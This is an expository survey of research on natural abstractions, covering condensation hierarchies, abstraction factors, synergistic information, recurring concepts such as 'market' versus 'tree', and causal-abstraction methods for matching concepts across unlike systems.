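Abram Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) uses clerks at an information desk to explain how shared concepts can be arranged. Guests ask one or more questions at once. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it bears on, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the guest's questions. The only aim is to minimize the amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, a separate notebook on differential equations with both tags saves the clerk from fetching the same material twice when a guest asks about both subjects.

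In the mathematical version, a model can have one latent Λ(S) for each set S of observables, though most of these latents are usually empty. The latents whose sets include an observable must together be enough to work out that observable. To answer a question about a set A of observables, someone reads every latent whose set overlaps A. The cost is the conditioned score:

score(A) = Σ H(Λ(S) | all Λ(T) where T contains S and more),

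with one term for each S that overlaps A. The entropies are conditional because anyone who reads a latent also reads those above it, so the notebook on fluid mechanics need not explain differential equations again. The score can't be lower than H(X_A), the entropy of the observables in question, because the reader ends up knowing them.

Here are the scores, in bits, for three models of the example. The first puts all five bits together at the top, the second stores a separate copy of each observable, and the third is the hierarchy.

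| Question | Least possible | One lump | Separate copies | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| X₂ | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| X₃ | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| X₁ and X₃ | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| X₂ and X₃ | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

A hierarchy needs the right latents in the right places. Suppose it stores g with a under X₁ and X₂, and another copy of g with u₃. Questions about a single observable still require the minimum number of bits, but any question that combines X₃ with another observable requires one bit more than the minimum.

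### Perfect condensation

A condensation is perfect if every question costs the least possible. Any excess has two parts. One is the dependence between latents that the latents above them do not explain, such as the duplicate copies of g and a in the second model. The other is information in the latents that the observables in question do not reveal. For example, someone who asks the first model about X₁ also has to read u₂ and u₃. Neither part can be negative, so a perfect condensation must meet two conditions:

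1. Any single observable in S determines Λ(S).
2. Given the latents above it, each latent is independent of all the others except those below it.

These resemble the two conditions for a natural latent, redundancy and mediation. The bag of two bent coins shows what happens when the first one fails. If each observable is a single flip and the coin's identity is the latent above them, answering a question about one flip takes 1.47 bits, although the flip's entropy is only 1 bit. The extra 0.47 bits are the uncertainty about the coin that remains once the flip is known. A question about both flips takes 1.94 bits, against a minimum of 1.68. Storing the flips separately would take 2 bits for both and 1 bit for either, so the coin is hardly worth including as a latent. If each observable is instead a batch of eleven flips, the excess for one batch almost disappears.

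### Which concepts do two condensations share?

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables. Eisenstat proved that, for every set S, Alice's latents at and above S together determine Bob's latents at and above S, and vice versa. He treats the latents at and above S, taken together, as the shared concept.

A single latent of Alice's, taken out of its bundle, need not match Bob's. Where Alice files a, Bob could file "a XOR g", which is 1 if a and g differ and 0 if they are the same. His condensation is also perfect, but his bit is independent of Alice's, so knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. The two agree once we include g, the latent above, because anyone who knows g can convert a into "a XOR g" and back.

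The proof uses the theorem that a mediator determines everything redundant. The latents that Alice attaches to both X₁ and X₂ are redundant because either observable is enough to work them out. In Bob's model, X₁ and X₂ are connected only through the latents that he attaches to both, so these latents mediate between the two observables and must determine Alice's. We repeat the step for information found in all three observables. Bob's latents for X₁ and X₂ are connected to X₃ only through the latents he attaches to all three, so those must determine Alice's top latent.

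When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up. If R is Alice's top latent and R′ is Bob's, then

H(R|R′) ≤ H(R|X₁) + H(R|X₂) + H(R|X₃) + I₁ + I₂,

where I₁ and I₂ are the amounts of unexplained dependence between Bob's latents at the two steps. Eisenstat's general theorem has the same form for other latents. It also lets us predict one of Alice's latents from a somewhat larger group of Bob's, since some of the information in her concept may have ended up in neighbouring concepts of his.

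Alice and Bob must start with the same observables, as with natural latents. Eisenstat calls these "given variables" because dividing up what one observes already involves concepts. Demski suggests thinking of them as questions that both people want to answer. Alice and Bob must agree on the questions but can disagree on the answers.

### Clusters of points

A less artificial example is a set of 36 points on a plane, in four clusters that form two groups. All four clusters have the same shape, either round or stretched along one of the two diagonals. The obvious hierarchy has four layers. The top layer holds the shape, which helps to describe all 36 points. The second holds the centre of each group, which helps to describe the points in that group, and the third holds the centre of each cluster, which does the same for the points in that cluster. The bottom layer holds each point's exact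 position relative to its cluster.

Other models can describe the same picture. One predicts each point from all the points before it. This records the full list of points efficiently, but someone interested only in the last point would have to read all the others first. Another model, like many neural networks that generate images, turns a single list of random numbers into the whole picture, and is efficient only for questions about the whole picture.

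The hierarchy is much better for most questions, though it isn't perfect. A single point gives a fairly good idea of where its cluster is but almost no information about the cluster's shape. Answering a question about one point therefore means reading up to 1.58 bits about the shape that can't be inferred from that point. A few more points from the same cluster would provide most of this information, so condensation suits systems in which the higher latents can be inferred from a small sample.

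It is a way to compare hierarchies, not to find them. The 36 points have about 69 billion subsets, and in principle each could have its own latent.

### From one natural latent to many

Any natural latent gives a simple condensation. We attach the latent to the set of all observables, attach the remaining detail of each observable to that observable alone, and attach nothing to the other sets of observables. If the mediation error is at most ε bits and each observable determines the latent to within ε bits, answering any question takes at most 2ε bits more than the minimum. The agreement theorem in *Natural Latents* is then a special case of Eisenstat's theorem, in which only the top latent is shared.

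A single condensation can contain many natural latents. For any group of observables, the bundle of all latents attached to at least two of them mediates between the observables, and one can work out the bundle with any one observable missing. If nearly all the information shared within the group belongs to latents attached to the whole group, one can work out the bundle from any single observable, so it is a natural latent in the strict sense.

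In the five-bit example, (g, a) is a natural latent of X₁ and X₂. The three observables together have no natural latent, because only g can be read from all of them, and X₁ and X₂ still share a given g. A hierarchy can therefore capture shared structure in systems that have no single natural latent.

### Concepts that need many observations

Perfect condensation requires every single observable to reveal all the latents above it, which is often too strict. One roll of a die reveals little about its bias, for instance. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a looser standard, almost perfect condensation, with three conditions:

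1. There are at most m latents.
2. Any collection of observables that includes more than k members of S determines Λ(S) to within ε bits.
3. Take any two families of latents such that each family includes everything above its members. Given the latents that belong to both families, the mutual information between the two is at most ε bits.

For example, suppose somebody draws several dice from a bag of biased dice, and each observable is the sum from rolling two different dice. One sum cannot reveal the bias of either die, but enough sums can.

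These conditions also limit how many errors add up when we compare two models. Suppose Alice has a latent attached to 1,000 observables, any 101 of which are enough to determine it. If one of Bob's latents has no effect on at least 101 of those observables, we can work out Alice's latent without it. We can rule out Bob's irrelevant latents one at a time, with a total error of no more than about 2mε bits. The remaining latents, which each affect at least 900 of Alice's 1,000 observables, almost determine her latent.

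Several of Bob's latents might cover that many. Eisenstat rules this out with a condition called well separated, which requires the sets of observables attached to any two latents to differ by more than a certain number, ignoring latents attached to only one observable. If Alice's and Bob's condensations are both well separated, their latents should match one to one. If only Alice's is, each of her latents should correspond to a group of Bob's. If neither is, a small number of Bob's latents should still determine each of Alice's, and vice versa. Eisenstat described these results informally, without full proofs.

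Ordinary scenes may easily not be well separated. In a photograph, the overall shape of a tree affects a large area, and the shape of one branch affects a smaller area inside it. To keep the two concepts apart, we must be able to work out the overall shape without looking at the branch. This is easy for a twig but not for a bough that makes up a third of the tree. It is harder still in scale-free systems, which have structures of every size. The number of observables is also a crude measure of how much they reveal, since a hundred neighbouring points in the photograph show less of the tree than a hundred scattered ones. Eisenstat has suggested requiring the points to be well spread out instead of just numerous.

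### Is reading the right cost to count?

Demski is enthusiastic about condensation but finds its model of thinking artificial, because it counts what a clerk has to fetch but not the work of calculating an answer from what was fetched. The rule that the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag is also hard to justify except by the theorems it makes possible. If clerks could choose what to fetch, the system that required the least reading would have a separate, fully compressed answer for every request, and shared concepts would be unnecessary. Counting storage as well as reading might make shared concepts worthwhile again, because separate answers take up a lot of space.

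Another version of the theory uses the lengths of written strings instead of entropies, so it applies to a particular dataset rather than a probability distribution. In *condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski describes a problem with this version. Writing down a coin flip takes at least one character, even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time. A notebook on the coin's bias would therefore save no space, although the bias is the latent the theory should identify. Recording the flips in batches would solve this, but it would also encourage lumping things together, which condensation was supposed to avoid. Demski would prefer to let symbols differ in length according to their probability, so that heads would take only about 0.00001 bits. He has not fully worked out how to do this.

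### Abstraction factors

Ruthenis starts from a different goal, the shortest complete description of a set of observables. If two observables contain the same information, a short description should record it only once. His method has four steps:

1. For every set of observables, collect the information that each member of the set contains.
2. Remove from each collection anything that already appears in the collection for a larger set containing it.
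3. Delete the collections that are now empty.
4. Place each remaining collection, or factor, below those that belong to larger sets containing its own.

In the five-bit example, the first two steps give these results:

| Set | Information in every member | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | g, a factor of all three | g |
| X₁, X₂ | g, a | a |
| X₁, X₃ | g | nothing |
| X₂, X₃ | g | nothing |
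| X₁ | g, a, u₁ | u₁ |
| X₂ | g, a, u₂ | u₂ |
| X₃ | g, u₃ | u₃ |

This is the same hierarchy as before, and its five factors contain 5 bits in all, the entropy of the whole system.

In a toy shop, the top factor would contain what all the products have in common. The next would contain what makes some of them toys, and below that would be one factor for toy cars and another for construction toys. A LEGO car belongs under both. Ruthenis points out that the second factor contains only what has to be added to "product" to get a toy, so it is not the concept "toy" itself and may have no clear meaning on its own. "Restoring" the factor, which means combining it with everything above it, recovers the concept. Restoring a gives (g, a), and restoring u₁ gives all of X₁. Restored factors are thus the same bundles that two perfect condensations must share.

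To predict one component of a machine, a person needs that component's own factor and the factors above it, but not the details of other components. Editing a single factor can change many things at once. If the top factor in a photograph is the lighting, changing it and restoring the factors below it would give the same scene in a different light.

Some things have more layers above them than others. X₁ has both a and g above u₁, while X₃ has only g above u₃. In the shop, a LEGO car sits below several layers, while a product that isn't a toy might sit directly below "product". Ruthenis calls this uneven stacking. His larger example is that Earth has cells, organisms, populations and societies, while Mars does not. We cannot move everything up one level simply by accepting a larger error everywhere, because Mars has no level that corresponds to "organism".

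One system can also have several hierarchies that barely interact. Ruthenis imagines a machine made of gears and pulleys. In its part–whole hierarchy, the state of the machine sits above the states of its modules, which sit above the states of the components. The same components also form a hierarchy of kinds, in which the general design of gears sits above each gear, the general design of pulleys sits above each pulley, and a toothed pulley comes under both designs. The method can produce both hierarchies because it uses only which observables share information, not why they share it. For the same reason, a factor's position is not enough to tell which hierarchy it belongs to.

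The method works neatly only if each observable determines the shared information exactly. For example, a coin and a slip of paper that records it wrongly one time in ten share 0.53 bits, but no fact about the coin can be read with certainty from each of them separately. Taken literally, the method would find no common factor and use 2 bits to describe a system with only 1.47 bits of entropy. Ruthenis expects approximate versions of the steps to work in practice but has not specified them.

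### Information that only a group carries

Both theories have trouble with synergy, which is information carried by several variables together and by none of them alone. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair bits and let X₃ = X₁ XOR X₂. Any two of the three bits are independent, but together they determine the third, so the whole system has an entropy of 2 bits.

This system has no perfect condensation. A latent attached to two or more of the bits would have to be readable from each of them, but no two of the bits share any information, so every such latent must be empty. We can therefore only store the three bits separately, so answering a question about all of them takes 3 bits when the minimum is 2.

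More generally, in a perfect condensation of three observables, the entropy of the top latent has to equal I(X₁;X₂) − I(X₁;X₂|X₃). In the example with five bits, this is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, which is the entropy of g. Here it would have to be 0 − 1 = −1 bit, but no latent can have negative entropy. Demski gives this as the reason some systems have no perfect condensation, or even an approximate one.

Choosing different latents only moves the extra bits elsewhere. Alice might treat X₁ and X₂ as basic and attach both to X₃. A question about all three variables then takes 2 bits, as it should, but a question about X₃ alone also takes 2, when it should take 1. Bob might treat X₂ and X₃ as basic and attach both to X₁. His scores match Alice's, but the latent attached to both X₁ and X₃ is X₁ in her model and X₃ in his, and these are independent. Because neither model scores well, the theorem does not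 guarantee that Alice and Bob share any concepts.

Ruthenis's method finds no redundancy between the bits either, so it also leaves three separate bits. To deal with synergy, he tried adding a variable for each set of observables that reveals as much as possible about the whole set and nothing about any smaller part of it. He then runs the original method on the old and new variables together. But this doesn't shorten the description. Even for two independent bits, the method would add their XOR and describe a 2-bit system with 3 bits. This is because adding a synergistic variable, unlike moving shared information into a higher factor, takes nothing out of the variables below.

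Ruthenis suspects that synergistic information is about the type of system one is looking at. Knowing that a cloud of particles follows Newton's laws as a solid body reveals almost nothing about any one particle but implies many relationships among them. If that is right, the laws of a system might count as further variables to be explained at the next level up, and the extra bit would not be an error. He described this idea as recent and possibly confused. A commenter suggested ignoring synergy and accepting less exact results, as condensation does, but Ruthenis replied that synergy is too common in the real world for that. The commenter also suggested adding a direct causal link from X₁ and X₂ to X₃, which Ruthenis thought workable but a little inelegant.

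### How much information is redundant?

Information theorists have a related method called partial information decomposition, which divides the information in a group of variables into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Ruthenis noticed that its steps closely match his own. The main difference is that it calculates only the size of each part, whereas he wants a variable for each. Sizes are easier to work with, because one can subtract some synergy from a total without saying which variable it came from.

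Researchers who use this method have not agreed on how to measure redundancy. Suppose we flip two independent coins and ask how much redundant information they give about the combined result. Each coin gives 1 of the 2 bits. If we define redundancy as the smaller of the two amounts, the answer is 1 bit, even though the coins are unrelated. If we count only what we can calculate from either coin alone, the answer is zero, which seems right. But this stricter measure also gives zero for a coin and a slightly unreliable record of it, which do have something in common.

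A commenter on Ruthenis's post mentioned a recent impossibility result that seems to rule out any general decomposition in which no part is ever negative. The commenter thought dividing up the entropy of the variables might be easier than dividing up the information they carry about something else. Ruthenis doubts that the dispute matters much for a universe with clear abstractions, where he expects the different measures to agree. He may be right, but he is assuming that the world divides up neatly, which a theory of natural abstractions should help to explain.

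### A dog and its atoms

The concept "dog" combines redundancy with synergy. One atom is not enough to identify the animal, but a small part of the body can be, so "dog" is neither redundant over individual atoms nor synergistic over all of them. The number of atoms needed depends on where they are. A compact sample that contains a whole strand of DNA can identify the dog with far fewer atoms than a sample scattered around the body.

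Ruthenis proposes getting from atoms to the concept "dog" in two steps. First, a feature such as skull shape or a DNA sequence is synergistic over its atoms, because it depends on their arrangement. Second, "dog" is redundant over those features, because each is enough to identify the animal. Similarly, many programs in different languages can sort a list, so what they do is redundant over the programs. Within any one program, however, sorting depends on the operations being in the right order, and you can hardly tell from a single operation what the program does.

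The second step needs a qualification. Someone who sees a dog's head can infer the rest of the dog only if they already know they are looking at an ordinary animal, since the head might otherwise belong to a statue or to an artificial creature made of parts of several species. According to Ruthenis, "dog" is synergistic over the features when anything is possible, and becomes redundant over them once we narrow the possibilities to ordinary animals. This plausibly explains how concepts at one level help to define those at the next, but he argues for it mostly with examples, and the definitions of synergistic and redundant variables remain unsettled.

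A commenter proposed a simpler definition that does not need separate synergistic variables. We could list every group of atoms that is enough to identify the dog, and say that "dog" is redundant over those groups. The groups could be of any size and could overlap. Ruthenis thought this was closer to the right definition than his own. This definition avoids having to choose one sample size for the whole body, but we would still need a way to find the groups without knowing in advance what they should reveal.

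### Structures that move

So far, each latent has belonged to a fixed set of observables, but many things move. In the Game of Life, a glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. After 40 steps, it includes none of the cells it started with. If the observables are the cells of the grid, it is unclear which of them the glider should be attached to.

In *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* (2025), Ruthenis considers attaching the glider's latent to the whole grid. This is possible, but the latent would have to be a complicated function that recognises a glider anywhere, and he found the approach soon became unmanageable. Dogs pose a similar problem, because they move and the number of cells in their bodies changes. Observables can also become connected to different things. The same light-sensitive cells in a person's eye respond to a dog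 and then to a television, and the front page of a newspaper is about different events every day.

Ruthenis proposes learning which abstractions tend to occur together and using this to guess where to look. For instance, someone who sees a dog should expect to see the same dog a moment later, probably close by. A learner would transform new data in different ways until a familiar pattern appeared. Some neural networks for images already do a simple version of this by applying the same detector at every position in a picture. Ruthenis wants to extend the idea to many other changes, such as a different viewpoint or a description in words, but he has not yet turned it into mathematics.

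The proposal is also circular. A learner needs known abstractions to recognise new instances, but it needs many instances, already matched up, to learn an abstraction. *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis's overview of the project, lists this as a separate problem for which he has only preliminary ideas.

Two commenters suggested ways to begin. One proposed variables that control how other variables are related. For example, the glider's position would determine which cells to examine to find its shape. The shape could then stay attached to the same places relative to the glider, but the learner would first have to discover that there was a position worth tracking. The other commenter doubted that a learner would need to try many transformations. If a single glider crosses an empty grid for 1,000 steps, marking every cell that changes will reveal its trail, even to someone who has never heard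 of gliders. A crowded grid would take more work because trails can cross and gliders can collide.

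## What separates a recurring abstraction from one tied to a single system?

A glider stays recognisable as it moves across one grid, but the concept "market" applies to very different systems, including a village fish market, a national economy and perhaps a colony of microbes that exchange nutrients. Thane Ruthenis asked whether anything precise separates concepts such as "vector" and "market", which would be useful even in a very different universe, from concepts such as "tree" and "my friend Alice". He hoped to build an AI that could solve problems in mathematics and engineering without being able to think about the real world, so he needed a way to filter out concepts about the world.

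Philosophers distinguish abstract things from concrete ones, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* notes that they have no standard account of the difference. Even a standard account might not answer Ruthenis's question, because the general concept "tree", unlike any particular tree, is as abstract as "market". Ruthenis considered four other criteria.

### Axioms and short descriptions

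His first idea was that people can define "vector" without mentioning the world, while defining "tree" seems to require pointing at trees. Eight axioms state how to add vectors and multiply them by numbers, and anything that obeys the axioms counts. But physicists can write down axioms for the laws of nature too, and a powerful enough reasoner could work out their consequences and find trees among them. Any finite pattern can also be defined without pointing at anything. For example, one could write out a tree's whole DNA sequence as a very long number.

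This suggests looking at the length of the definition. "Vector" has low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can specify it. The laws that produce trees may also be short, but picking out trees from everything else those laws produce takes many bits. Specifying their location in space takes relatively few of these. If the Earth is one of 10²⁴ planets, about 80 bits are enough to identify it. Specifying the results of chance takes more, because every event in the history of life that could equally well have gone either way adds another bit.

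The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) reviews the standard theorem that changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits. The theorem helps little with a concept as short as "vector", because the fixed number may be larger than the whole description.

Some purely mathematical concepts also have very long definitions. A commenter gave the example of an enormous list of random numbers, and added that a neural network that recognises trees is itself a mathematical object. Ruthenis was more concerned about concepts that people build up in stages, where each may be easy to define in terms of earlier ones. Such a sequence can lead to "tree" as well as to advanced mathematics, so limiting the length of each step would not stop a reasoner from reaching concepts about the real world.

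### Can events change a concept?

Ruthenis tried to distinguish recurring abstractions from those tied to a single system by whether events can change them, since trees can die out but nothing that happens can alter vectors. This criterion fails under both interpretations Ruthenis found. If changing a concept means changing what it applies to, then painting every leaf purple would affect "tree", but blowing up the Earth would also affect "market" and "agent" by reducing the number of both. If concepts are timeless, then painting every leaf purple would leave even "green-leaved tree" unchanged, although nothing would fit it any more, and "tree" would be as safe from events as "vector".

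He still suspected that causes had something to do with the distinction, and a commenter developed the idea. The commenter suggested that physical concepts group things that are roughly similar in size, behave alike and belong to one web of causes. Trees and animals, for example, shape each other. Vectors, by contrast, are used to describe both gravity and noses, which are unrelated. The commenter saw a difficulty with animals in books, which do not form a coherent group with real ones.

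Similar size is also a loose requirement, since "animal" covers both mites and whales. And markets influence one another when traders buy in one and sell in another. The useful part of the suggestion may be the distinction between concepts that require a causal connection and those that don't. Two markets can both be markets without ever having had contact, but a plant with no connection to the Earth is not an Earthly tree, even if it looks like one.

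### Turning up in more than one place

Ruthenis found recurrence the most promising criterion. He imagines a single hierarchy of all the useful concepts for our universe. "Earthly tree" appears in it once, above all the individual trees. But "market" is part of many other concepts, including those for particular shops, countries and types of goods, and even for some biological and physical systems. Similarly, "agent" helps to describe animals, people, companies and governments.

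One objection is that people reuse specific concepts too, as when they treat companies as persons or when programmers call a branching data structure a tree. Ruthenis replies that people soon drop the specific details. Someone who starts by thinking of a government as a person will gradually drop the human traits until only "agent" is left, and can then add the traits peculiar to governments.

The tree in a novel is a harder case, since "tree" then seems to appear in a second place. Ruthenis calls it a pointer to the original concept, which is in the book because a mind copied it. But one could also call "the US market" a pointer to "market" with American details added. He answers that gravity and fluids both involve vectors, and neither case was copied from the other. In his sense, then, a concept recurs only if it appears again without copying. This seems a reasonable fix, but it makes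 recurrence depend partly on the concept's history, which nobody can check by examining the concept alone.

Another commenter thought recurrence was just simplicity. They argued that whether removing details from "human" gives us "agent" depends on the language in which we write the definitions, because in some languages the definition of "human" would not contain that of "agent". We therefore have to choose a language, and the natural criterion is simplicity. Ruthenis agreed that recurring abstractions are usually simple but thought there could be exceptions, such as mathematical concepts whose full definitions are as long as that of "tree".

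He also suggested that if moving between levels of organisation scrambles concepts at random, short ones are more likely to turn up twice. He described the chance as inversely proportional to a concept's length, but if the scrambling is like flipping coins, each extra bit halves the chance. Among a million independent places, a particular 10-bit pattern would turn up about a thousand times, while a particular 40-bit pattern would have about a one-in-a-million chance of turning up even once.

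By this reasoning, if a concept with a long definition occurs in many places, copying is probably the reason. Ribosomes, which make proteins in cells, are very complicated and occur in every known type of cellular life, all of which seems to have a common ancestor. Recurrence is therefore no sign of simplicity when it results from copying, though it probably is one otherwise. But a simple concept need not recur, since countless short definitions describe nothing that anyone has ever found.

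A practical objection is that nobody can tell which concepts recur without first learning a great deal about the world. Ruthenis accepted this and planned to let a system learn about the world and then remove whatever was specific to it.

### Spheres and shapes

Another reply tried to use logic to distinguish truly abstract concepts from others. "Is a sphere" applies to objects, such as a ball, while "is a shape" applies to properties, such as being a sphere. Likewise, a tomato can be red but cannot be a colour. If e stands for objects and t for the values "true" and "false", "is a sphere" has type e → t and "is a shape" has type (e → t) → t. The commenter proposed that all truly abstract concepts have more complex types, like that of "is a shape".

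This distinction is precise, but it doesn't separate recurring abstractions from those tied to a single system. "Market" applies to particular markets just as "tree" applies to particular trees, so they have the same type. "Kind of Earthly tree" applies to properties, such as being an oak, but it is as tied to the Earth as "Earthly tree" is. Another commenter distinguished classes such as "doctor" from objects such as "Sally", but doubted that there is a further sharp distinction between "market" and "tree".

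### Five cases

Ruthenis's examples are fairly clear ones. DNA and money are more awkward:

| Concept | Definable without pointing at the world? | Short description? | Can events change what it applies to? | Recurs without copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthly tree | Only through the laws of physics and a long address | No | Yes | No |
| DNA | Yes, as a type of molecule | Fairly short for the molecule, very long for a genome | Yes | Not in any known case |
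| Money | Yes, as something traders accept in order to trade it again | Yes, given "market" | Yes | Yes, in separate human societies |
| Market | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vector | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes |

Immunity to events cannot be the distinction Ruthenis wanted, because only "vector" has it and "market" does not. DNA has a definition as general as that of any other molecule, but as far as anyone knows, organisms have it only because they inherited it. If explorers found unrelated life that also used DNA, that would show DNA had arisen independently more than once, but its definition would stay the same. Several societies seem to have started using money independently, but they were all made up of humans, so this is weaker evidence of recurrence than the fact that vectors describe both gravity and fluids.

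"Earthly tree" fails the last test mainly because of the word "Earthly". Trees have evolved independently many times, and tall plants with woody stems could evolve on another planet. "Tree" in that sense might recur, but "tree descended from the Earth's first plants" cannot.

### Is a species a kind or an individual?

Biologists and philosophers have argued about a similar ambiguity for half a century. In 1974 the biologist Michael Ghiselin argued that a species is an individual, not a class, and the philosopher David Hull soon agreed. Gold is a class, because anything with the right atoms is gold, wherever it came from. On this view, a species begins at a particular place and time, can change, and cannot come back once it has died out. If animals exactly like tigers evolved on another planet, they would not be tigers, because they would not belong to the same line of descent. "Tiger" would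 then be the name of one large thing, as "Alice" is the name of one person.

On this view a tiger is part of its species, as a cell is part of the tiger. The step from the animal to the species therefore belongs to the part–whole ordering, though it looks like a step in the kind ordering. Ghiselin does treat the general category "species" as a kind, whose members are the particular species, so life elsewhere could have species of its own. The distinction between a particular species and the general category is very close to the one between "Earthly tree" and "market". It also improves on the criterion about events, because it depends on whether something must share a particular history to fall under the concept.

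The obituary *Vale Michael Ghiselin* (2024) reports that, until quite recently, philosophers of biology largely accepted the argument that species are individuals. Some of the resistance concerned the word "individual", which suggests a unit whose parts work together. The essay *what is an individual* contrasts a football team with a group of people who happen to be in the same room, and points out that species do not seem to be organised like a team. The obituary's preferred term for species, "historical particulars", avoids this objection because organisms can share a history without working together.

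Other critics think species are kinds as well as individuals. *Species are, at the same time, kinds and individuals* (2019) argues that each species is both a whole made of parts and a class whose members share some of a cluster of properties. *Species* takes the slightly different position that each species is a particular thing and also an example of its own kind, which is defined loosely enough to allow blurred edges. Ghiselin denied that species are natural kinds and thought his 1997 book had answered every objection published by then.

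The combined views seem to fit the awkward cases better. Tiger-like animals on another planet would have the tiger's properties without its history, so "tiger" would have recurred only if the speaker defined it by those properties rather than by that history. The same goes for "tree" and "DNA". If so, recurrence is a property of a definition, and a word can have one definition that recurs and another that does not.

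### The same concept over different observables

Using recurrence as a criterion requires a way to tell whether concepts found in different systems are the same. The theorem in *Natural Latents* compares the latents of two observers who assign the same probabilities to the same observables. It therefore doesn't apply to a concept found in both a fish market and a colony of microbes, which have no observables in common.

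Treating the two systems as a pair of observables does not identify the abstraction they share. Suppose someone in each of two galaxies has a copy of the bag of bent coins, draws a coin, and flips it repeatedly. The coin's identity plays the same role in both systems, but the flips in one galaxy give no information about the flips in the other. The only latent that both sets of flips determine is a constant, which contains no information.

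The bags share a table of probabilities. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* proposes, in similar but general terms, collecting the laws of many systems in a library and looking for what they have in common. The simplest rule would be that two systems match if renaming the values in one table produces the other. This is too strict, since a bag whose coins land heads 89% and 11% of the time, instead of 90% and 10%, would not match. It is also too lax, because any two events with equal chances of happening or not happening would match.

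Systems can also differ in their number and type of parts. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* gives the example of a device that adds two-bit numbers, which someone could build from logic gates, streams of water or star systems that exchange asteroids. We can read the sum from a device's parts once we know how it represents numbers, but knowing only that it adds numbers tells us almost nothing about what it is made of. Listing every possible adder under one label would not explain what they have in common.

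A formal definition of recurrence would therefore have to allow matches between systems with different parts, tolerate small differences, exclude contrived matches, and distinguish independent recurrence from copying.

### Shared descriptions

The introductory post on *Natural Latents* treats the general properties of dogs as a natural latent between individual dogs. Someone who knew nothing about how markets work could likewise learn about one market from another, even if the two had never been in contact. But the learner would already have to know that both were markets and how their parts corresponded.

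*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* applies the idea to single instances, without probabilities. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that favours the shortest programs that reproduce its data. In the story, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink, asks for "one of those" and gets what they expected. The puzzle is how the bartender knew which features of the drink mattered. If a string of bits describes each drink, a further string is a natural latent of the drinks when it meets two conditions:

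1. Together with a separate note of the details of each drink, it gives nearly the shortest description of the whole collection.
2. Together with the details of any one drink, it gives nearly the shortest description of that drink alone.

If the customer and the bartender each find such a string, a short program can convert either string into the other.

The overlap between two strings x and y is K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. For example, suppose two markets follow the same rules, which take 1,000 bits to write down, and each has 200 bits of unrelated details. Describing them separately takes 2,400 bits, while describing them together takes about 1,400, so they share about 1,000 bits. They can share this information even if they are in different galaxies, whereas the bags of coins could not share information while the probabilities were fixed and known.

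However, the method assumes that both reasoners have already divided the world into the same drinks, which the post calls its "most egregious simplification". It also puts each drink in exactly one category and requires that drinks in different categories share nothing beyond background knowledge. Recurring abstractions overlap much more than this allows. An ant colony, for example, might be both an agent and a market. Two things can also share information for reasons other than a common recurring abstraction. A shop shares information with its country partly because the country contains it, and two copies of a novel share almost everything.

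Another problem is that the method is least reliable for simple concepts such as "vector", which are the most likely to recur. Its formulas hold only up to errors that grow with the logarithm of the complexities involved. For a million-bit description this logarithm is about 20, and the errors can be several times larger. A concept that takes 50 bits to define could be too small to distinguish from the errors, while a long stretch of copied DNA would be easy to detect.

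Hu also defines concepts through descriptions of single strings. The theory divides a person's experience into parts so that anyone can work out a missing part from the others, and concepts compete to explain new experience in the fewest bits. One person can teach another the concept "avocado" with a few examples, because the second person can reconstruct the rest from their own experience. This explains how two minds in one world come to share a concept, but it does not provide a test of whether two unlike systems are both markets.

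*Algorithmic causal structure emerging through compression* (Wendong, Buchholz and Schölkopf, 2025) shows how causal structure and symmetries can emerge when a learner compresses data from several environments. A mechanism that works in many environments has to be described only once, which is a form of recurrence. However, the framework does not define in general what counts as the same across unlike systems.

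### Translating one system into another

A commenter on *three kinds of ontological foundations* wrote that the field still needs an account of what makes two things instances of the same object. The commenter suggested comparing what each object lets us predict about its immediate surroundings, and requiring those predictions to stay similar when one "transports" the object to another place and time. This might work for two water bottles, but it is harder to apply to a fish market and a microbe colony, because their surroundings consist of different variables.

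Research on causal abstraction offers a way around this problem by comparing how a detailed causal model and a coarse one respond to interventions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the coarse model fits if changing the detailed system and then translating it gives the same result as translating it first and then making the corresponding change to the coarse model. Two systems with no observables in common could both count as markets if each had a translation into the same coarse model, in which, say, a smaller supply raised the price. The paper also allows the outputs to differ slightly.

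*Parasite Features* (2026) describes a strict version of the test for neural networks. A researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies the state of certain neurons from one run into the other. The network fits a proposed algorithm if its output always matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

The difficulty is that some translation nearly always works. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that one exists between neural networks and algorithms under fairly mild conditions. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), these are roughly that the network gives the right outputs, is large enough to contain the algorithm, and loses little information in its layers. With no limits on the translation, every such network implements every algorithm for its task. In the experiments in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, flexible translations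 even mapped algorithms onto networks that could not do the task. By the same reasoning, a free enough translation might map a market onto almost any complicated system.

One natural restriction would be to count the length of the translation as part of the description. A translation as long as a full account of the system would then not shorten the description, while a short one that worked for many systems would be good evidence of a shared abstraction. But the length would again depend on the language used, and a short translation would not show whether the match came from copying. Of the recent proposals, causal abstraction comes closest to defining when abstractions in different systems are the same, but researchers still have to supply the coarse model, divide each system into variables and decide which translations to allow.

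## Why do unlike systems share the same abstractions?

If short translations turned both a fish market and a microbe colony into the same coarse model, we would know that they were alike but not why. There are four possible explanations. Differences between parts may cancel out when many of them act together. A system's behaviour may depend on only a few combinations of its many parameters. Evolution, competition or training may push systems made of different materials towards the same working structure. Or a structure may be so simple that it often turns up by chance.

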